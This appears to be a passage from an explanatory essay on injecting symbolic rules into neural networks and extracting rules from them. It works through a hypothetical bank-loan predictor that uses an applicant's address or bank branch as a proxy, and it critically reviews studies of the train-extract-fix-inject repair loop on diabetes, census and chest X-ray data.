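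The last remedy works here because a network that never receives the address can't output it under another name. It needs inputs that engineers can separate, which is hard when one photograph shows both the pedestrian and the traffic light, or when a bank statement has the customer's address at the top. Concept labels apply more widely, but they cost money, and reducing that cost is a large part of the appeal of learning from rules and final outputs alone.

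The shortcut does no harm until somebody relies on the concepts, for example by telling an applicant that she has high debt, or reuses them under another rule. But those uses are the main reason to prefer a model with symbolic rules over an ordinary network with the same accuracy. Before relying on the concepts, the bank should check them against the truth for a sample of applicants. A consistency score can't replace that check, because it would be 100% for all 27 readings.

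### Writing the rules

Ciatto and colleagues describe the need for handwritten knowledge bases as the drawback of injection. Someone has to know the rules, express them in logic and get them right. The methods differ in what happens when a rule is wrong. Suppose 40 of the 50 applicants of type 111 would default. KBANN would start by approving them and learn from the records to reject them. A predictor trained with a penalty with λ at 0.5 would also learn to reject them. A penalty with λ at 2, or a layer that guaranteed the rule, would make the bank lend to all 50. Strict enforcement gives the bank more control, but it also prevents the predictor from using the data to correct a wrong rule, so it makes most sense for rules that people have good reason to trust.

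Rules that are sensible separately can still conflict. If the bank added "if income is high, approve" without deleting an older rule that rejects people with high debt in the district, no output for type 111 could satisfy both. The chance of satisfying the rules would be zero, the semantic loss would be infinite, and a layer that guarantees the rules would have no output to allow. For simple rules about yes/no features, a program can check for contradictions in advance. Unintended consequences are harder to find. Towell and Shavlik observe that as the rules in a set interact more, it becomes difficult to predict all the effects of changing one. Stan and colleagues also warn that specifications can become outdated, as a fixed definition of "high income" would after years of inflation.

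Some knowledge can be hard to inject even when people agree on it. Most methods accept only knowledge graphs or propositional logic, which can't express recursive rules, meaning rules that refer to themselves. For example, a bank might want to say that a company is risky if it has defaulted or if a risky company owns it. This rule covers chains of ownership of any length, but most networks perform a fixed number of steps, so an engineer would have to limit the rule to, say, three levels.

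General rules can also expand into many statements, because many methods need a separate copy for every case. With 1,000 people who could each guarantee any of the others, "If someone's guarantor has a high income, approve" becomes 999,000 statements. Calculating the penalty can also take a lot of computation. The 24 outputs in the path experiment have nearly 17 million combinations, and adding up the permitted ones directly would be slow. Xu and colleagues avoided this by first compiling the rule into a compact circuit, but for some rules no efficient way to do this is known.

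Finally, a rule about one applicant's output can't express a requirement about groups. A regulator's demand that the approval rate in the district be at least 80% of the rate elsewhere doesn't determine which residents should get loans. An engineer could add a penalty for the gap between the two rates. But a layer that checks applicants one at a time could not guarantee that the requirement is met, because any single decision is compatible with it.

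## Repairing a predictor by extracting, correcting and injecting rules

Engineers might repair a predictor by combining rule extraction, which can show people its faults, with injection, which can impose rules on it. Ciatto and colleagues propose a "train-extract-fix-inject" loop, in which engineers train a predictor, extract rules from it, correct any that are wrong, and inject the corrected rules into the predictor. They can then extract rules again and repeat the process.

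Ciatto and colleagues compare this to debugging. A programmer can read a program, find the error and change exactly the part that is wrong. A neural network's weights are hard to read, and engineers generally have to retrain the network instead of editing it. In the loop, they read the extracted rules and edit the network by injecting corrected ones.

The comparison is imperfect because a programmer edits the program itself, while people in the loop edit a description of the predictor. The predictor changes only if the injection works. If it fails, a bank could have corrected rules and a predictor that still has the fault.

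Researchers had already combined injection and extraction in the opposite order. *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* presents a method for the last step of a process in which engineers build rules into a network, refine them by training the network on data, and extract the improved rules. In the newer loop, people instead correct what the network learned from data.

### What the loop assumes

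The loop repairs a fault only if four things are true:

1. The extracted rules contain the fault.
2. Someone who reads the rules recognises it as a fault.
3. Injecting the corrected rules removes the fault without doing damage elsewhere.
4. If the fault remains, a second extraction reveals it.

Ciatto and colleagues present the loop as an opportunity and report no experiment with it, but the loan example can show how each premise might hold or fail. If the bank decides that addresses should not affect loans, the predictor is faulty because it rejects the 50 applicants of type 111 but approves people outside the district with the same finances.

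### A short rule and a full one

An engineer who allows only one feature in the extracted rules will get "approve if income is high", with a fidelity of 95%. The rule doesn't mention addresses, so readers won't object to their use and the bank won't repair the predictor. The first premise therefore fails, and so does the fourth, because a second extraction with the same limit would produce the same rule whether or not the predictor still used the address.

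However, the engineer could discover the exception by listing the 50 applicants on whom the rule and the predictor disagree, who account for the missing 5% of fidelity.

The bank could fix the fault without noticing it by injecting the short rule. A layer that guaranteed "approve if income is high" would give all 50 people their loans. But it would also remove any exception the bank wanted to keep, such as one that rejects people with forged payslips.

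Now suppose the engineer extracts the full rule, "approve if income is high, unless debt is high and the address is in the district". A manager sees the address and objects. He can remove it in two ways:

- If he deletes the whole exception, the rule becomes "approve if income is high", and the bank approves 600 people instead of 550.
- If he deletes only the words about the address, the rule becomes "approve if income is high, unless debt is high". The bank then approves 400 people. The 50 applicants still get no loan, and 150 people outside the district lose theirs.

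Both versions ignore the address. The extracted rule shows the manager where the address matters, but he has to decide what the bank should do instead.

Suppose he deletes the whole exception and the engineer injects the new rule with a penalty for breaking it. With a weight of 0.5, the penalty is too weak to change the 50 rejections. A second full extraction still contains the old exception, so the bank can see that the repair failed. With a weight of 2, the second extraction gives "approve if income is high". The engineer can also check all eight types of applicant to confirm that only type 111 has changed. All four premises now hold, although nobody has yet shown that the 50 people will repay.

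In this case, though, the bank hardly needs to inject the corrected rule, because it could use the rule itself to make decisions. Injection is more useful when the rules depend on a network to recognise something in an image, or when they leave out much of what the predictor has learned, although rules that leave out a lot are also more likely to miss the fault.

### When another feature replaces the address

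Suppose the bank deletes the address from its data and trains a new predictor, but keeps a record of which branch each applicant uses. As before, everyone in the district uses the eastern branch and nobody else does. The new predictor learns to reject high earners with high debt who use the eastern branch, and these are the same 50 people.

Extraction works perfectly here, and the rule it produces contains the fault. The second premise fails, because a reader who doesn't know where the branch's customers live has no reason to object to the rule. He might think it sensible if he believed the eastern branch was careless about checking applications. A second extraction would produce the same rule.

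Substitutes are rarely this exact. Suppose instead that 90% of district residents and 10% of other people use the eastern branch. Of the 200 applicants with a high income and high debt, 60 use it, 45 from the district and 15 from elsewhere. The records mark 45 of these 60 as "reject", so the predictor learns to reject all 60. Among people with these finances, it approves 10% inside the district and 90% outside. Hiding the address leaves most of the unequal treatment in place, and the predictor also rejects 15 people from outside the district who would otherwise have been approved.

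An auditor with the addresses could detect the problem by comparing approval rates for people with the same income and debt. The bank should therefore keep the addresses for testing, even if it never gives them to the predictor.

### Experiments with diabetes records

Sirocchi and Montagna (2024), in *Integrating Symbolic Knowledge and Machine Learning in Healthcare*, tried a version of the loop on the records of 768 women from the Pima population, about 35% of whom were diagnosed with diabetes within five years. They started with two rules from public health guidelines. One predicts diabetes for people with a body mass index (BMI) of at least 30 and a glucose level of at least 126. The other predicts that people with a BMI of at most 25 and a glucose level of at most 100 are healthy. The researchers built these rules into a neural network, trained it and extracted six rules from it. They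 then injected the four extracted rules that predicted diabetes, first one at a time and then all together, into new networks that also included the guideline rules.

In *Symbolic Knowledge Injection & Extraction for Autonomous Learning*, Magnini (2026) used the same records and nearly identical guideline rules, but no extracted rules. Magnini started with a network trained only on data and trained it further to satisfy the rules, as an engineer might do to repair an existing predictor. The results are averages over 50 random splits of the data.

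| Network | Accuracy | Diabetes cases found | Diabetes predictions that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sirocchi and Montagna: data only | 77.1% | 76.5% | 64.3% |
| With guidelines | 74.1% | 78.7% | 59.8% |
| With guidelines and the most helpful extracted rule | 75.4% | 82.5% | 60.9% |
| With guidelines and all four extracted rules | 77.1% | 76.9% | 64.3% |
| Magnini: data only | 75.4% | 66.5% | 64.4% |
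| With guidelines | 74.7% | 72.5% | 62.0% |

In the first study, using the most helpful extracted rule together with the guidelines raised the share of diabetes cases found by 6 percentage points compared with the network trained only on data, but it also raised the share of healthy women wrongly flagged from 22.7% to 28.4%. Among 1,000 women, 350 of them with diabetes, the network would find 21 more cases and raise 37 more false alarms. This may be a good tradeoff, since a false alarm usually leads only to further tests.

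This experiment is weak evidence for the loop of extracting, correcting and injecting rules, because the researchers chose which extracted rules to inject but didn't correct any. The most helpful rule predicted diabetes for women with a BMI above 40.75 even if their glucose was 121.5 or lower, and it was right about only 12 of the 33 women it covered. (The paper labels these counts as test results, but the counts for the six rules add up to all 768 women in the dataset.) Someone looking for faulty rules might well have deleted this rule.

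Some of the differences may also be due to chance. Injecting the guidelines lowered accuracy by 3 points here, but raised it by 0.7 points in another experiment in the same paper.

If the bank skipped the correction step and injected the extracted rule about high debt in the district unchanged, it would build the old fault into the new network, although training might reduce its influence.

Magnini also measured how often the networks followed the guideline for women at high risk, and found that injection raised the rate from 82.0% to 87.4%. Following the guideline every time would not have been ideal, because only about 71% of the women it flagged in Sirocchi and Montagna's analysis had diabetes.

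In a separate experiment on census records, Magnini added a penalty to the cost function for differences between groups. The network was 85.27% accurate, and its rates of positive predictions for men and women were almost equal. This kind of repair needs no extracted rules. It could also help with the eastern branch, because the penalty applies whichever feature causes the unequal outputs. The bank would need its applicants' addresses during training to calculate the penalty.

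The thesis also presents a design for the full loop in a system where several programs exchange extracted rules, but Magnini writes that a practical implementation is "still missing".

### Correcting a model through its explanations

Other researchers have corrected particular faults without extracting a complete set of rules. In *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017), Andrew Ross, Michael Hughes and Finale Doshi-Velez let people mark features that should not affect an output. Training then penalises the model for being sensitive to those features. For a marked feature xⱼ, the method adds this term to the cost function:

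λ (∂/∂xⱼ Σₖ ln pₖ)²

Here pₖ is the model's probability for output k. The term is zero if a slight change in xⱼ leaves all the probabilities the same.

In the loan network with two hidden units, the address adds 1 to the total through h₁ and subtracts 3 through h₂. The penalty depends on the combined effect, −2, so training can adjust both units until their effects cancel, and the engineer doesn't need to know which unit to edit.

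The method has two weaknesses in this example. The derivative measures the effect of a slight change, but an address is either inside the district or outside it. A flexible network could be insensitive to slight changes around both values and still treat the two values differently. Marking the address also does not stop the network from using the branch.

In explanatory interactive learning, the model gives an explanation for one example, a person accepts or corrects it, and engineers use the correction in training. Correcting examples individually is tedious, so *Right for the Right Concept* (2020) lets people write a general rule. In its images of simple objects, the colour gray coincided with one class in the training set but not in the test set. A single rule that gray is irrelevant greatly improved test accuracy for that class and slightly improved it overall. Since the test images lacked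 the coincidence, this is good evidence that the model relied on it less. However, the researchers knew about the coincidence in advance, so the experiment didn't test whether people would notice it.

Measuring only whether a model obeys the new rule is less convincing. In *Neural-Symbolic Integration for Interactive Learning and Conceptual Grounding* (2021), a user can query an image network using logic. The network classified quaggas, extinct relatives of the zebra with partly brown coats, as zebras because they were horse-like and striped. The researchers added a rule that only black and white animals could be zebras. After five rounds of retraining, the network satisfied the rule to a degree of 0.94 out of 1. It still recognised the quagga as horse-like and striped, with a score of 0.97, so it had kept those two concepts. But the network was trained to satisfy the rule, so the 0.94 is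 not an independent check. The network could score well while misjudging which animals are black and white.

### The closest attempt at a full loop

Ngan, Phelan and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Neural-Symbolic Cycle*, extracted rules, corrected them and then injected them. They trained a network to detect pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, in chest X-rays. They used 400 images for training and 80 for validation, with equal numbers of healthy and affected patients. The network was right 96.2% of the time.

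The researchers treated each image filter in the network's last convolutional layer as either on or off, and extracted a decision tree that used five of the filters. The tree was right 94.5% of the time and agreed with the network 98.2% of the time. They also matched filters to parts of the chest so that a clinician could judge whether the tree made sense. The clinician removed one filter with no clear meaning and two that responded to the area around the right collarbone, and replaced them with two filters for the areas where airways and blood vessels enter the lungs. The corrected tree was right 94.8% of the time.

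Finally, the researchers trained a much smaller network to imitate the corrected tree, without using the true diagnoses. The smaller network was right 93.8% of the time. If both networks' figures come from the 80 validation images, it made two more mistakes than the original network.

This shows that an expert can read extracted rules, object to some of them and pass the corrections on to a network with little loss of accuracy. It is less clear that the original network was faulty. The three filters may have been harmless, since discarding them hardly changed the tree's accuracy.

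Accuracy also can't show whether the new network ignores the collarbone. The network might match the tree's outputs by using parts of the image that the clinician didn't intend it to use, just as the loan predictor used the branch instead of the address. Ngan and colleagues could check this by extracting rules from the new network, or by altering the collarbone in test images to see whether the outputs change. Their main results instead compare accuracy and training losses.

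None of these studies both completes the loop and independently confirms that the loop removed a known fault. In a stronger test, researchers would plant a fault and ask people who didn't know about it to find it in the extracted rules. The researchers would then inject those people's corrections, extract rules again, and test the predictor on new cases where the fault would change the output. They should also compare the loop with simpler repairs. For example, once the bank's manager has noticed the exception for the district, an engineer could change the 50 records from "reject" to "approve" and retrain the predictor without injecting any rules.
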